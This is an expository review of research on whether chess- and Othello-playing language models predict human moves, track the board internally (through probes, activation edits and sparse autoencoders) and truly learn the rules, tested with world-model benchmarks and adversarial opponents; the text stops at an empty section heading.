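GPT-3.5 is a general language model from OpenAI that, as far as Zhang and colleagues know, had no special training in chess. They gave it the games in PGN and recorded the move it gave next. It did better than two models built for the purpose, with the record of human play as ground truth for all of them.

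### Why the ceiling is below 100 per cent

Nobody could predict human moves with 100 per cent accuracy because, as Tang and colleagues note, even the same player won't always make the same move in the same position. An accuracy of 57 per cent is therefore not as poor a result as it would be in a test of arithmetic.

Suppose in some position 40 per cent of players choose move A, 35 per cent choose B and 25 per cent choose C. The best prediction is A, and it will be right 40 per cent of the time. The highest possible accuracy on a whole test is the average, over its positions, of the share of players who choose the most popular move. Nobody knows this figure, because most positions in the record occur only once.

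The example also exposes a weakness of the measure. A model that gives the three moves their true probabilities has an accuracy of 40 per cent, and so does one that gives A 90 per cent and the others 5 per cent each. If the first model played by drawing moves at random from its probabilities, as a faithful imitator should, it would match the player even less often:

0.40² + 0.35² + 0.25² = 0.345, or 34.5 per cent

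*Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) makes the related complaint that move accuracy fails to capture the natural variability of human decisions.

Perplexity, where lower is better, is 2.9 for the model with the true probabilities and 6.3 for the overconfident one. Tang and colleagues report an average of 4.07 for Maia-2, which is roughly the uncertainty of a choice among four equally likely moves, and 4.67 for the best of the Maia models. Perplexity is the more relevant score for studying a population, because the less popular moves are part of what people play.

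The ceiling on accuracy probably varies with rating. Monroe and colleagues found that accuracy levels off at around 50 per cent for weak and average players, and that larger models hardly improve it. They suggest that these players' moves are simple to model but inconsistent, so little of the remaining error is avoidable. Strong players are more consistent, but their reasons are harder to learn. Maia-3 made its largest gains in predicting strong players' moves, up to 5 percentage points over earlier models that don't search ahead.

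Accuracy also depends on what information the model is given. In a version of Maia-3 with 5 million parameters, adding the seven previous positions raised accuracy from 54.0 to 55.4 per cent, and going back further brought no gain. The earlier positions barely affect which moves are legal or good, but they provide some information about the player's plans and habits. *Otter* (2026) describes a model that also takes account of time. It reached 55.23 per cent on rapid games, compared with 47.61 per cent for a version given only the position.

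### The effect of the clock

The data for Maia, Maia-2 and Maia-3 all exclude moves made in a rush, because the developers considered them close to random. Dziwniel and Lu (2026), in *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess*, kept these moves and trained two versions of one model, one with information about the clock and one without. They tested both on about 1.5 million positions from May 2026. The version with the clock was only slightly more accurate overall, at 56.2 per cent against 55.5. The gap was wider when players had less than 5 per cent of their starting time left, at 59.1 per cent against 56.6.

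They also drew moves at random from each model's probabilities and scored them with Stockfish in centipawns, the usual unit, each worth a hundredth of a pawn. People lost an average of 60 centipawns per move when they had plenty of time and 136 when they had almost none. The model without the clock played slightly worse than people in the first case and 14.9 centipawns better in the second. Pooling all the positions would partly cancel these two errors and make the model look more human than it was in either situation.

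In positions where players were very short of time, they made serious mistakes on 11.6 per cent of moves. The model with the clock made them on 11.4 per cent, and the model without it on 9.5 per cent. Dziwniel and Lu then gave the model with the clock the same boards but changed the clock to show plenty of time, and its rate fell to 9.0 per cent. Only the clock had changed, so the model must have been using it.

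The size of their largest model's lead over Maia-3 depends on which positions are counted. Only 35 per cent of their positions qualify under Maia-3's own test rules, and on these the model leads by 57.88 to 57.46 per cent. On the full set it leads by 56.79 to 55.45 per cent, a gap about three times as wide. The narrower test is fairer to Maia-3, which never saw hurried moves in training, but the wider one is closer to how people play online. Choosing between them is a matter of judgement, unlike checking a move against the rules of chess.

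### When the record runs out

McIlroy-Young and colleagues observe that chess positions "usually occur once, and then never again". For a position that has occurred once, the record contains one move by one player. That is enough to check whether a model predicted the move, but not to estimate how often people would play it.

Even when a position recurs, it takes many games to estimate how often people play a given move. If the true frequency is 40 per cent, a sample of 10 games will give an estimate between about 10 and 70 per cent roughly 95 per cent of the time. With 1,000 games, the margin of error shrinks to 3 percentage points. For a separate study of common mistakes, McIlroy-Young and colleagues found over a million positions that had occurred more than 10 times, but almost all came from the beginning or end of a game. The move-matching tests leave out openings, where the record is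 fullest, because models can memorize them.

*Predicting Human Chess Moves* (2025) uses n-gram models, which rely on the record more directly than the neural networks do. They predict a move from how often it has followed the few moves just before it, and each skill level has its own model. Their accuracy falls around the 50th half-move, or 25 moves by each side. The study attributes this to the greater uncertainty of the middle game, but a shortage of matching sequences in the data could also cause it.

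Each added condition leaves fewer positions to check against. Zhang and colleagues' test set has 884,049 positions, but only 205 come from games rated above 2850, so results for that group have a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. Monroe and colleagues had to add newer games to compare models at the highest and lowest ratings.

Individual players are even harder to predict, and they differ from the average of their rating band. Frisoni, Molfetta and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture of Masters*, argue that a model trained on everybody's games blurs personal styles and suppresses rare but effective choices. They trained separate models on ten grandmasters, with about 1,200 to 11,000 games available for each. Some of these collections may be too small. According to *Matilda* (2026), earlier researchers who fine-tuned Maia on one person's games improved its accuracy by 4 to 5 percentage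 points, but needed at least 5,000 games. With about 1,000 games, the original Maia was often the better predictor. A newer method, Maia4All, needs only about 20 games because it starts from players who resemble the target player, so its predictions depend heavily on other people's moves.

When positions occur only once, researchers can pool them. If a model gives a 40 per cent probability to one move in each of 10,000 different positions, players should have made about 4,000 of those moves. Tang and colleagues made this kind of comparison for Maia-2's forecasts of who would win. But the pooled result is an average, so a model's probabilities could be too high in half of the positions and too low in the other half and still match the total.

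Positions reached by random moves, like those Stöckl used, usually have no record of human play. The rules still determine which replies are legal, but to check the probability a model gives to each one, researchers would have to show the position to many players and ask each for a move.

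## Recovering the board from the model

A legal move late in a game suggests only indirectly that a model has kept track of the pieces, because most of the other pieces could stand elsewhere without making the move illegal. Researchers have therefore tried to recover the board itself, first from the moves a model generates and later from its internal activations.

### A map drawn from moves

Feldman and Bucchiarone wanted to map what people believe, and they used the chessboard as a test case. They start from Herbert Simon's parable of an ant whose winding path comes from following simple rules over complicated ground. If behaviour depends on rules and surroundings, they reason, then someone who knows the rules and watches the behaviour can work out the surroundings. In this test, the behaviour was the moves their fine-tuned GPT-2 generated.

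They treated each square as a point and each generated move as a link, so a pawn move from c2 to c4 linked those two squares. To favour close neighbours, they required the two squares to form a triangle of links with some third square. A layout program called Force Atlas then arranged the points by making them all repel one another while links pulled connected points together, so squares with many links in common ended up side by side.

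In the resulting picture, column a was on one side and column h on the other, the rows were similarly ordered, and lines between opposite corners crossed at roughly right angles. Feldman and Bucchiarone compared the picture with a real board by "a cursory visual inspection". They could have measured the match by comparing distances in the picture with distances on the board for all 2,016 pairs of squares.

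The triangle rule probably had little effect. If two squares are in different rows and columns, a rook can reach both from a square that shares a row with one and a column with the other. If they are in the same row or column, a rook can reach both from any other square on that line. So once the sample contains every rook move, any two squares pass the rule, even the start and end squares of an illegal move. The layout more likely comes from the large number of short moves. For example, most of the links from d2 led to nearby squares, although a few reached as far as d7 and d8.

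The researchers also built a tool that plots a route across the map. The user picks two squares and the program draws a straight line between them. From each square on the way, the "coarse" version moves to the linked square closest to the line, which often means a long jump. The "granular" version picks the square with the smallest value of

√(length of the step² + distance from the line²)

and therefore takes short steps, typically of one square. Feldman and Bucchiarone plotted both kinds of route between opposite corners and describe the moves as overwhelmingly legal. This is movement legality again, and different pieces make the steps. A coarse route can start with a rook's move and continue with a knight's, so no single piece could follow it.

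The paper concludes that the model "creates an accurate latent representation of the chessboard". Latent means hidden inside the model, but the paper's map comes from the model's output alone. The low rate of illegal moves also explains why the routes were legal. Nearly every link was a possible move, so nearly every step of a route made from links was too.

A model could produce these links without representing the board's layout. Chess moves use only 1,792 pairs of starting and destination squares, far fewer than the number of lines of text used for fine-tuning. The model could have learned each pair as a separate association between two names, much as a commuter can memorize which stations have direct trains without knowing where the stations are.

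The obvious baseline is a map of the human games made in the same way. Feldman and Bucchiarone had already put those moves in a similar table, but they report no map of them. If that map looked the same as the model's, the model's map would add nothing to the finding that its moves resemble human moves. A map from the model trained on 50,000 lines would also have been useful. That model got most bishop moves wrong but only 0.06 per cent of rook moves. If its map also resembled a chessboard, visual inspection would be a very weak test.

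The routes tended to keep to the central columns, which Feldman and Bucchiarone attribute to the habits of human players. That explanation is hard to judge from four routes. The program also chooses squares by their position on the map, regardless of how often players use them, so human habits could affect a route only through the shape of the map and the links available.

### Reading the board from activations

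A language model processes each token in a series of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, which it passes to the next, and the model calculates the probabilities of the next token from the last layer's activations. If the model tracks the board, the position should be recoverable from these numbers.

In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained two models from scratch on 16 million Lichess games in PGN, with each character as a token. One had 8 layers and 25 million parameters, and the other had 16 layers and 50 million. Their moves were legal 99.6 and 99.8 per cent of the time, respectively. They could not have done this by repeating whole games from memory, because every game in a random sample of 100 differed from all the training games by the tenth turn.

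Karvonen then trained linear probes on the activations. Each layer of these models outputs 512 numbers. For every square, a probe calculates 13 weighted sums of these numbers, one for each of the 12 kinds of piece and one for an empty square, and predicts the option with the largest sum. He fitted the weights on 10,000 games and tested them on another 10,000, none of which the models had seen in training. A linear probe is too simple to work out a position from a list of moves, so if it succeeds, the model must already have done most of that computation.

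Earlier research on the board game Othello had found that a model represents each piece as belonging to the player to move or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. Karvonen therefore trained separate probes for White's turns and Black's turns. As a control, he also probed models of the same design with random, untrained parameters.

| Model | Squares classified correctly | Player skill classified correctly |
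|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, trained | 99.6% | 90.5% |
| 8 layers, trained | 99.1% | 88.6% |
| 16 layers, random | 74.7% | 69.3% |
| 8 layers, random | 75.0% | 70.2% |

A probe can get about three-quarters of the squares right without a trained model, presumably because many squares are empty and others usually hold the same piece. But empty squares don't explain the trained models' results. Karvonen reports F1 scores, which penalize both missed pieces and false detections and have a maximum of 1. For the trained 16-layer model, the scores are at least 0.98 for every type of piece, compared with 0.47 to 0.67 for the random model.

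For skill, the ground truth is the players' Elo ratings. The probe had to distinguish players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050. Most players in the data were rated between 1550 and 1900, so this test leaves them out. When Karvonen had the probe predict the rating itself, the average error was 150 points, compared with 215 for a random model. The model seems to pick up how well people are playing, as expected if this helps it predict their moves, but the classification task makes this ability look more precise than it is.

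### From squares to whole positions

Even a low error rate per square can leave many positions with a mistake somewhere. If errors on the 64 squares were independent, an accuracy of 99.6 per cent per square would mean that the probe gets the whole board right in

0.996⁶⁴ ≈ 0.77, or 77 per cent of positions

For the 8-layer model, at 99.1 per cent per square, the same calculation gives 56 per cent.

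The errors are unlikely to be independent. If the probe puts a knight on the wrong square, for example, it will usually be wrong about the knight's real square as well. At 99.6 per cent accuracy per square, a board has about 0.26 wrong squares on average, so even if the errors are not independent, at most about 26 per cent of boards can contain an error and at least 74 per cent must be entirely correct. The more the errors cluster on the same boards, the more boards are entirely correct.

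*Chess-World-Model*, a benchmark from Walker and Lyons, scores whole positions directly, counting one as correct only if all 75 labels are right. Walker and Lyons trained their models on 10 million human games to output the full state of the game after every move, so no probe is needed. One small model, a Transformer like GPT-2, got 99.45 per cent of labels and 74.44 per cent of positions right. If the errors were independent, it would have got only about 66 per cent of positions right, so the errors do cluster in the same positions.

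Larger models get nearly every position right in human games. Walker and Lyons compared the Transformer with three recurrent designs, which update a running summary of the game after each move. At the largest size, about 35 to 43 million parameters, the four designs got between 99.95 and 99.99 per cent of positions exactly right.

The models did less well on games of random legal moves. When these games were cut to the same lengths as the human ones, the range was 96.60 to 99.03 per cent. Uncut random games average 328 moves, counting both sides, compared with 69 for human games, and on these the range fell to between 61 and 81 per cent. The largest Transformer tracked 99.61 per cent of human games without a mistake, but only 4.87 per cent of the uncut random games. Every move in the random games also occurs in the training data, so only the positions were new to the models.

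Karvonen's 99.6 per cent also comes from human games, and the probes might do worse on random ones. The comparison has limits, though, because Walker and Lyons gave their models the correct position after every move during training, while Karvonen's models had only the moves.

Accuracy per square can also mislead because it counts empty squares. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, trained models with GPT-2's architecture on games in UCI notation, including the Lichess games that Karvonen had used. For their basic model trained on the Lichess games, the probe classified 96.98 per cent of all squares correctly, but only 91.82 per cent of squares that held a piece or that the probe labelled as holding one. As a game goes on and pieces leave the board, the probes get worse at locating the rest, but the growing number of empty squares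 keeps the overall accuracy high.

### Changing the board inside the model

A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about the board, but the model might not use that information to choose its moves. One way to find out is to intervene on the activations, changing the information about the board, and see whether the moves change to match.

Karvonen first let the model choose a move, such as moving the pawn from c2 to c3. He then deleted that pawn from the model's internal board by subtracting the probe's direction for "my pawn on c2" from the activations in several layers. He left the text of the game unchanged. If the internal board guides the model, its next moves should be legal on a board without the pawn. He tested 5,000 positions and sampled five moves in each.

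| Model | Legal on the original board | Legal on the altered board |
|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, no intervention | 99.9% | 40.5% |
| 16 layers, with intervention | 85.4% | 92.0% |
| 8 layers, no intervention | 99.8% | 41.0% |
| 8 layers, with intervention | 81.8% | 90.4% |

The rate without an intervention is low mainly because the model often moves the piece that should be gone. Some of the improvement could therefore come from merely making the model less likely to move that piece. That can't explain all of it, because in the 16-layer model 92.0 per cent of moves were legal on the altered board and only 85.4 per cent on the original, so at least 6.6 per cent were legal only on the altered board. In Karvonen's example, the model treats the deleted pawn's square as empty and moves a queen there.

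After the edits, about one move in twelve was still illegal on the altered board. Deleting the pawn on c2 also made the other pawns less distinct in the probes' output. When Karvonen tried a range of strengths for each edit and kept the best one, about 98 per cent of moves were legal. This figure is a best case, because he chose each strength after checking the results.

Karvonen also edited the model's representation of skill. He averaged the activations over 2,000 games between strong players, subtracted the average over 2,000 games between weak players, and added the difference to the model's activations. Against the weakest level of Stockfish, this raised the 16-layer model's score only from 69.6 to 72.3 per cent, while subtracting the difference lowered it to 11.9 per cent. When games began with 20 random moves, adding the difference raised the score much more, from 16.7 to 43.2 per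 cent. The skill probe had classified 99.4 per cent of such games as weak play, so Karvonen suggests that the model was continuing them as weak players would. That fits the model's training, which rewards predicting the next move rather than playing well.

Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, found similar effects in a 12-layer model trained from scratch on UCI games. Their edits with linear probes had a success rate of 88 per cent, measured by the probability the model gave to legal moves. They also report that the activations for a position do not depend on the order of moves that led to it, which is what one would expect if the model represents the board rather than merely storing the list of moves.

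Balogh and Jelasity, by contrast, conclude that the board recovered by the probe has little causal connection with the predicted moves. In their models, the probe and the final step that predicts the next token both use the last layer's activations. For each of the two, the researchers calculated the gradient, the direction in which a small change in the activations would increase the error fastest. If the probe and the move prediction relied on the same information, these directions should be related. The researchers compared them by cosine distance, which is 0 for identical directions and 1 for perpendicular ones. The averages for their 24 models ranged from 0.966 to 1.000, so the gradients were almost perpendicular.

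Some models were also trained together with their probes, which rewards the model for making the board easy to read. On the Lichess games, the probe then got practically every square right. But the model's rate of legal moves was 99.83 per cent with joint training and 99.85 per cent without it. Joint training also did little to improve soundness, which requires the model's chosen move to be legal after every legal game prefix.

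The studies differ in several ways that could account for the disagreement.

| | Karvonen | Davis and colleagues | Balogh and Jelasity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notation | PGN, one character at a time | UCI | UCI |
| Layers in the model | 8 or 16 | 12 | 12 |
| Layers probed | All | All | Last only |
| Piece labels | Player to move or opponent | White or black | White or black |
| Causal test | Edits to activations | Edits to activations | Comparison of gradients |

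Notation and labels are unlikely to be the reason, because Davis and colleagues made successful edits with the same choices as Balogh and Jelasity. The layer is a more likely reason. Karvonen's probes for squares worked best at layer 6 of 8 and layer 12 of 16. When he edited only one layer of the 8-layer model, the best middle layer gave 85.5 per cent legal moves on the altered board. The last layer gave 42.5 per cent, hardly better than the 41.0 per cent without any edit.

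By the last layer, the model's choice of move is probably almost fixed. In *Decoding Chess Mastery*, Davis and Sukthankar studied the chess model trained by Toshniwal and colleagues, which also has 12 layers. They converted the activations at each layer directly into scores for the next token. By layer 9, these scores closely resembled the final ones, with a median cosine similarity of 92 per cent. They looked only at the first ten moves of each game, where prediction may be easier.

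The gradient result is therefore compatible with the successful edits. It is good evidence that a probe can read the board accurately from the last layer without showing how the model chooses its moves. It is much weaker evidence about the middle layers, where Karvonen changed those choices. Averages can also hide a connection, since gradients that agree in some positions and conflict in others would cancel out. The natural next step is to compare the gradients layer by layer in the same models.

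### A map from inside the model

Research on Othello gives an example of a map based on internal activations. In this game, players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board and flip any lines of enemy discs they enclose. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2026) studies OthelloGPT, a model trained on 20 million game transcripts.

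Ordinary linear probes represent "my disc on c4" and "your disc on c4" as unrelated directions. Lee and colleagues designed a probe that learns one list of numbers for each square and one for each possible content of a square, and combines them to describe the board. They gave it no information about which squares are neighbours. When they plotted the 64 lists for the squares, the points formed a saddle-like surface in which the board's rows and columns were visible.

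The probe also read 99 per cent of squares correctly. The researchers then used it to flip or remove discs in the model's internal board, and the model's predicted moves matched the legal moves on the altered board with almost no errors. They searched for the best edit strength in each position, so this result is another best case. Still, the experiment provides two pieces of evidence that the 2020 map lacks: the layout comes from the model's activations, and changing the internal board changes the predicted moves.

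### Sparse autoencoders

Unlike a probe, which can find only what a researcher has trained it to look for, a sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It is a small network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of patterns, called features. It has many more features than activations, but a penalty during training keeps most features inactive at any one time. Researchers hope each feature will then stand for a single recognizable idea.

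For ordinary language, nobody has a list of the right ideas to compare the features with. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, turned to chess and Othello because such a list is easy to write there. For chess, they used 768 yes-or-no facts, one for each of the 12 kinds of piece on each of the 64 squares. They trained more than 500 autoencoders on activations from Karvonen's 8-layer model and scored them in two ways:

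- Coverage takes the feature that best matches each fact, measured by its F1 score, and averages these scores over all the facts.
- Board reconstruction uses features that are right at least 95 per cent of the time when they signal a fact. It combines them to predict the whole board in new games, and scores the result without counting empty squares.

| Method | Coverage | Board reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
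| Autoencoder on a random model | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Autoencoder on the trained model | 0.48 | 0.85 |
| Linear probe on the trained model | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The low scores for the random model show that the features reflect something the chess model learned. Reconstruction can be much better than coverage because a feature may respond only to a particular arrangement of pieces that includes, say, a knight on f3. That feature is a poor match for "knight on f3", but several such features together can locate the knight in most games. The linear probe scores higher than the autoencoders, which suggests that they miss part of what the activations contain.

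Autoencoders with 8,192 features did better than those with 4,096 on the measures based on known facts about chess, but no better on the standard measures, which are how few features are active and how well the model still predicts when it runs on the reconstructed activations. Karvonen and colleagues point out that the chess scores depend on which facts the researchers think to list, and that comparable facts would be hard to find for natural language.

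A feature that matches a fact about the board may partly track something else. In a five-day project, Kutasov and Steinberg examined 30 features that had appeared to identify perfectly whether the player to move was in check. Raising their values in positions without a check made a king move by far the most likely choice, so the features influence the model.

PGN marks a check with a plus sign, which is redundant because the position already shows the check. When Kutasov and Steinberg left the sign out, the 30 features were almost never active, and the share of legal moves fell from nearly 100 to about 60 per cent. The model predicted the missing sign about 97 per cent of the time, so it could recognize the checks from the moves. The features therefore depended heavily on the notation. However, a missing sign in the training games meant that there was no check, so the altered text gave the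 model conflicting information.

Sparse autoencoder features have also been less useful than linear probes for editing the board. In experiments by Davis and colleagues, edits based on these features succeeded 41 per cent of the time, less than half the rate for probes.

In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) looked for signs of broken rules instead of board positions, again in OthelloGPT. Linear probes could separate legal from illegal moves and distinguish three kinds of violation, such as placing a disc on an occupied square. The researchers also built a detector that needs no labelled examples. It compares how far the activations shift from one move to the next with the usual shift at that stage of a game. It scored a random illegal move higher than a random legal one about 68 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. With the best of eight types of sparse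 autoencoder, this rose to about 75 per cent.

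## Whether a model that passes knows the rules

The larger of Karvonen's two chess models made legal moves 99.8 per cent of the time. To conclude from this that the model had learned the rules, we must also assume that no model could score so well without them and that the test positions are a fair sample of all the positions that legal play can produce.

The conclusion also combines three claims: that the model is reliable on ordinary games, that it is reliable on all legal games, and that it uses the rules internally to choose its moves. A high score on recorded games directly supports only the first. Even in ordinary games, the model has many chances to fail. If errors are independent, a model that scores 99.8 per cent will make at least one illegal move in about 13 per cent of games that last 70 moves, counting both sides.

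### A near-perfect score without any knowledge

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) challenge the idea that a high score requires knowledge. They invented a game called cumulative Connect-4, in which two players take turns dropping disks into a grid of seven columns that each hold n disks. Players may choose any column that still has room, and the game ends when the grid is full.

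Suppose a program ignores the game and picks one of the seven columns at random. It can't make an illegal move until some column is full. With n = 1,000, a column can contain any number of disks from 0 to 1,000, so the share of possible positions with no full column is

(1000/1001)⁷ ≈ 0.993, or 99.3 per cent

In all these positions the program's next move is certain to be legal. It would get an almost perfect score on a test of next moves, although it has no information about the board.

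Chess is much less forgiving of random guesses. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, and chess moves use 1,792 pairs of squares, so a program that picked a pair at random would make a legal move less than 2 per cent of the time. Random guessing can't explain a score of 99.8 per cent. But the example still applies to chess in a weaker form, because a model has to find only one legal move at each turn and may need only part of the position to do so. If it has lost track of the pieces on one side of the board, it can still move a knight on the other.

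In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) took models that predicted Othello moves and fine-tuned them to write out the board. The boards often contained mistakes, but the legal moves on an incorrect board frequently matched those on the real one exactly. This is evidence that the models had recovered enough of the board to determine which moves were legal.

Vafa and colleagues prove that a model has fully recovered the rules if, after every legal sequence, it gives some probability to every legal next token and none to any illegal one. But the usual test checks only the model's first choice, in a sample of positions. And as cumulative Connect-4 shows, a model can score almost perfectly and still be far from recovering the rules.

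### Comparing what can follow

Vafa and colleagues design a stricter test by treating a game as a finite automaton, which is a finite list of states with rules for which token leads from one state to another. In cumulative Connect-4, the state is the number of disks in each column. The Myhill–Nerode theorem implies that, for any two states in an automaton with no redundant states, some sequence of moves is legal from one and illegal from the other.

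That sequence may have to be long. Suppose column 1 contains 990 disks in one state and 998 in another, and the other columns are equally full in both states and have plenty of room. The next disk can go in any column in either state. Players can drop two more disks into column 1 from either state, but a third is legal only in the first. A test that checks only the next move would miss this difference.

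The researchers therefore use two tests that check further ahead. In the compression test, two sequences lead to the same state, and the model should allow the same continuations after both. In the distinction test, the sequences lead to different states, and the continuations the model allows should differ where the legal ones do.

More formally, let the sequences s₁ and s₂ lead to the states q₁ and q₂. The true boundary is the set of shortest continuations that are legal from q₁ and illegal from q₂. In the example, three disks in column 1 belong to the boundary between the state with 990 disks and the state with 998. The model's boundary is the set of shortest continuations that it accepts after s₁ and rejects after s₂. A model accepts a continuation if it gives every token in it a probability above a chosen threshold, which was 1 per cent in the main experiments. The scores are:

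- Recall is the share of the true boundary that the model accepts after s₁ and rejects after s₂.
- Precision is the share of the model's boundary that is in fact legal from q₁ and illegal from q₂.

The distinction test reports both. In the compression test, the two sequences lead to the same state, so there is no true boundary and anything in the model's boundary is an error. The researchers draw 30 continuations that the model accepts after one sequence and check whether it also accepts them after the other. A single rejection counts as a failure.

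The program that picks columns at random shows why both tests are necessary. It gets a perfect score on the compression test because it allows the same moves after every sequence, but for the same reason its recall in the distinction test is zero.

The compression test can fail a model of human play that has learned the rules. Maia-3 predicted people's moves better when it also had the previous positions, so a good model of human play should give the next move slightly different probabilities when players reach the same position by different routes. If a legal move has a probability of 1.1 per cent after one route and 0.9 per cent after another, the test counts this as an error, even if the model has learned that the move is legal. A failed compression test is therefore weak evidence that a model has not learned the rules, unless the model also makes illegal moves.

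### Taxi rides in Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues applied the tests to models that gave directions for taxi rides. Their map of Manhattan had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence named a starting point and a destination, then listed the turns as compass directions, such as north or southwest. One model learned from shortest paths, another from shortest paths varied to imitate traffic, and a third from random walks through the streets. The researchers trained all three from scratch, using GPT-2's design.

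| Training routes | Next turn legal | Intersection identified by a probe | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest paths with traffic | 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The figures for legal turns are rounded, and no model was perfect. These figures alone give no reason to prefer one model to another, but the models differ clearly on the other tests.

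The researchers also tested detours, sometimes replacing the model's turn with a different legal one and letting it continue from there. Replacing a tenth of the turns at random cut the share of valid routes from the shortest-path model from 99 to 8 per cent. The random-walk model did much better, with 74 per cent of its routes still valid when they replaced three-quarters of the turns at random, and 51 per cent when they always substituted the legal turn to which the model gave the lowest probability.

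They also tried to draw the map that the random-walk model seemed to be following. They had it generate routes for 6,400 pairs of starting points and destinations, then fed the routes to a program that placed the intersections at their real locations. The program used real streets wherever it could and added a false street only when a route contained an illegal turn. The resulting map had many false streets, some of which passed over others or left an intersection in a different direction from the one on their label.

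As a control, the researchers added random errors to correct routes at the model's error rate. The map built from these routes looked much more like Manhattan, so a few scattered mistakes would not have produced the model's map.

Vafa and colleagues tested two Othello models that other researchers had trained, one on championship games and one on synthetic games. The two did about equally well on the older tests. But the championship model scored 0.00 for compression and 0.27 for distinction recall, while the synthetic model scored 0.98 and 1.00. Vafa and colleagues also tested the models with detours, in which they replaced some of the moves. With 1 per cent of moves replaced at random, the championship model's share of fully legal games fell from 100 to 66 per cent, and with 10 per cent replaced it fell to 5 per cent. The synthetic model's share stayed at or above 96 per cent in every detour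 test.

For the championship model, the detours are better evidence than the compression score because they led to plainly illegal moves. The model probably made them because strong players avoid most legal moves, so their games show little of what the rules allow.

### The street map and the chessboard map

Unlike the 2020 chessboard map, the street map looked wrong, although both models nearly always made legal moves. Much of this difference comes from how the researchers drew the maps.

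Feldman and Bucchiarone's layout program placed each square according to all its links, so a few wrong links would hardly have shifted it. In the street map, the intersections are fixed and every false street is visible. If Feldman and Bucchiarone had drawn the model's moves on a real chessboard, with the illegal ones in red, readers could have seen up to 503 errors. A layout program might also have made the taxi model's streets look fairly orderly.

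The maps also test different abilities. The chess model didn't have to keep track of any pieces. The taxi model's routes contain only compass directions, and whether "north" is legal depends on which intersection the taxi has reached. The model has to keep track of the taxi over dozens of turns to produce a correct street map.

The same problem arises with the street map. A wrong turn could mean that the model's map is wrong, or that the model uses a correct map badly. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) argue in *World Modeling in Transformers* that the random-walk model used a correct map badly. For 99.6 per cent of intersections, they could tell from its activations, with at least 90 per cent accuracy, when the taxi was there.

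The researchers also checked whether the model used this information. They chose cases in which the taxi was one move from its destination, and edited the activations to place it at another intersection that was also one move away but required a different turn. In 200 such cases, the model chose the turn that was correct from the new intersection 93 per cent of the time. It never chose that turn without the edit, and chose it 8 per cent of the time when the researchers inserted a random intersection.

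The errors came mainly from long rides. In the rides used for the street map, the destination was typically 32 moves from the start, compared with 9 in training. When a ride had already run long and the destination was still far away, the pattern of activity that marked the current intersection became weaker. Patterns for other intersections then interfered, and the model sometimes made a turn that would have been legal elsewhere. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the correct pattern after every move, the share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5 to 97.3 per cent, and success on their version of the detour test rose from 63.1 to 71.9 per cent. This supports their explanation, though more than a quarter of the detour rides still failed.

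They also reinterpret the compression scores. In all 146 pairs of routes to the same intersection, including the 94 that failed the test, the activations indicated the correct intersection after both routes. The model had represented the two routes as ending in the same place, and the failures arose in the difficult continuations that followed.

This defence applies only to the random-walk model. For the two models trained on shortest paths, Beckmann and colleagues could identify just 12.7 and 17.1 per cent of the intersections with 90 per cent accuracy, so the original verdict on them stands. The training task can also matter. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports better results on all its Manhattan measures for a model that also learns to predict its own next internal state.

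### An opponent that looks for mistakes

The other premise, that the test positions are a fair sample, is easiest to examine with the idea of soundness, which requires a model's chosen move to be legal after every legal game prefix. Write W(s) for the set of legal moves after the prefix s, and m(s) for the model's choice. In symbols, the requirement is

m(s) ∈ W(s) for every legal prefix s after which a legal move exists

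A model is sound if it never makes an illegal move, even if there are many legal moves it would never make. Balogh and Jelasity chose this standard because of two theoretical results. In general, a learner can't work out exactly which sequences are legal from examples alone, even for fairly simple formal languages, but it can in principle learn to generate only legal ones. Soundness also requires no probability threshold, since only the move the model chooses counts. Tests can prove a chess model unsound by finding one illegal reply, but no practical number of them can prove it sound.

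To look for such replies, Balogh and Jelasity trained 24 models with GPT-2's design, one for each combination of six collections of games and four training methods. Three collections contained random legal games. The other three were high-quality games from a database, games played by the engine Stockfish, and human games from Lichess. Half of the models learned to predict the next token as usual, and the other half learned to spread probability evenly over the legal choices. Within each half, some models also trained jointly with a board probe.

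The 12 models trained on the largest collections, of 8 to 16 million games, made legal moves 99.75 to 99.98 per cent of the time on games they had not seen. The researchers then had each model play Black against several opponents that made only legal moves. Each trial began with one of 1,000 openings, which were the first ten moves of games from the model's training data. The model always played its most probable move and lost the trial if that move was illegal.

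The strongest opponent looks one move ahead. For each legal move a, it checks the model's probabilities for the reply and finds the most probable illegal one. It then plays the move for which this probability is highest:

choose a to maximize the largest M(b | s, a) over all illegal replies b

Here M(b | s, a) is the probability the model gives to the reply b after the prefix s and the move a. The opponent chooses its move without regard to how strong it is, so it may give away its queen to reach a position that the model handles badly.

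None of the 24 models was sound, and most failed in nearly every trial against at least one opponent. The four trained on 10 million random games failed against the strongest opponent in 97 to 99 per cent of trials. The most resistant models learned ordinary next-token prediction from 16 million human games. Without a joint probe, such a model failed in about 39 per cent of trials, even though 99.85 per cent of its moves on the test games were legal.

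Model design doesn't explain these failures. When Balogh and Jelasity repeated the study with the design of the LLaMA language models, the strongest opponent beat the corresponding Lichess model in 66 per cent of trials. The original model's failure rate rose to 65 per cent when it drew each token at random from the four most probable ones.

### Unfamiliar openings

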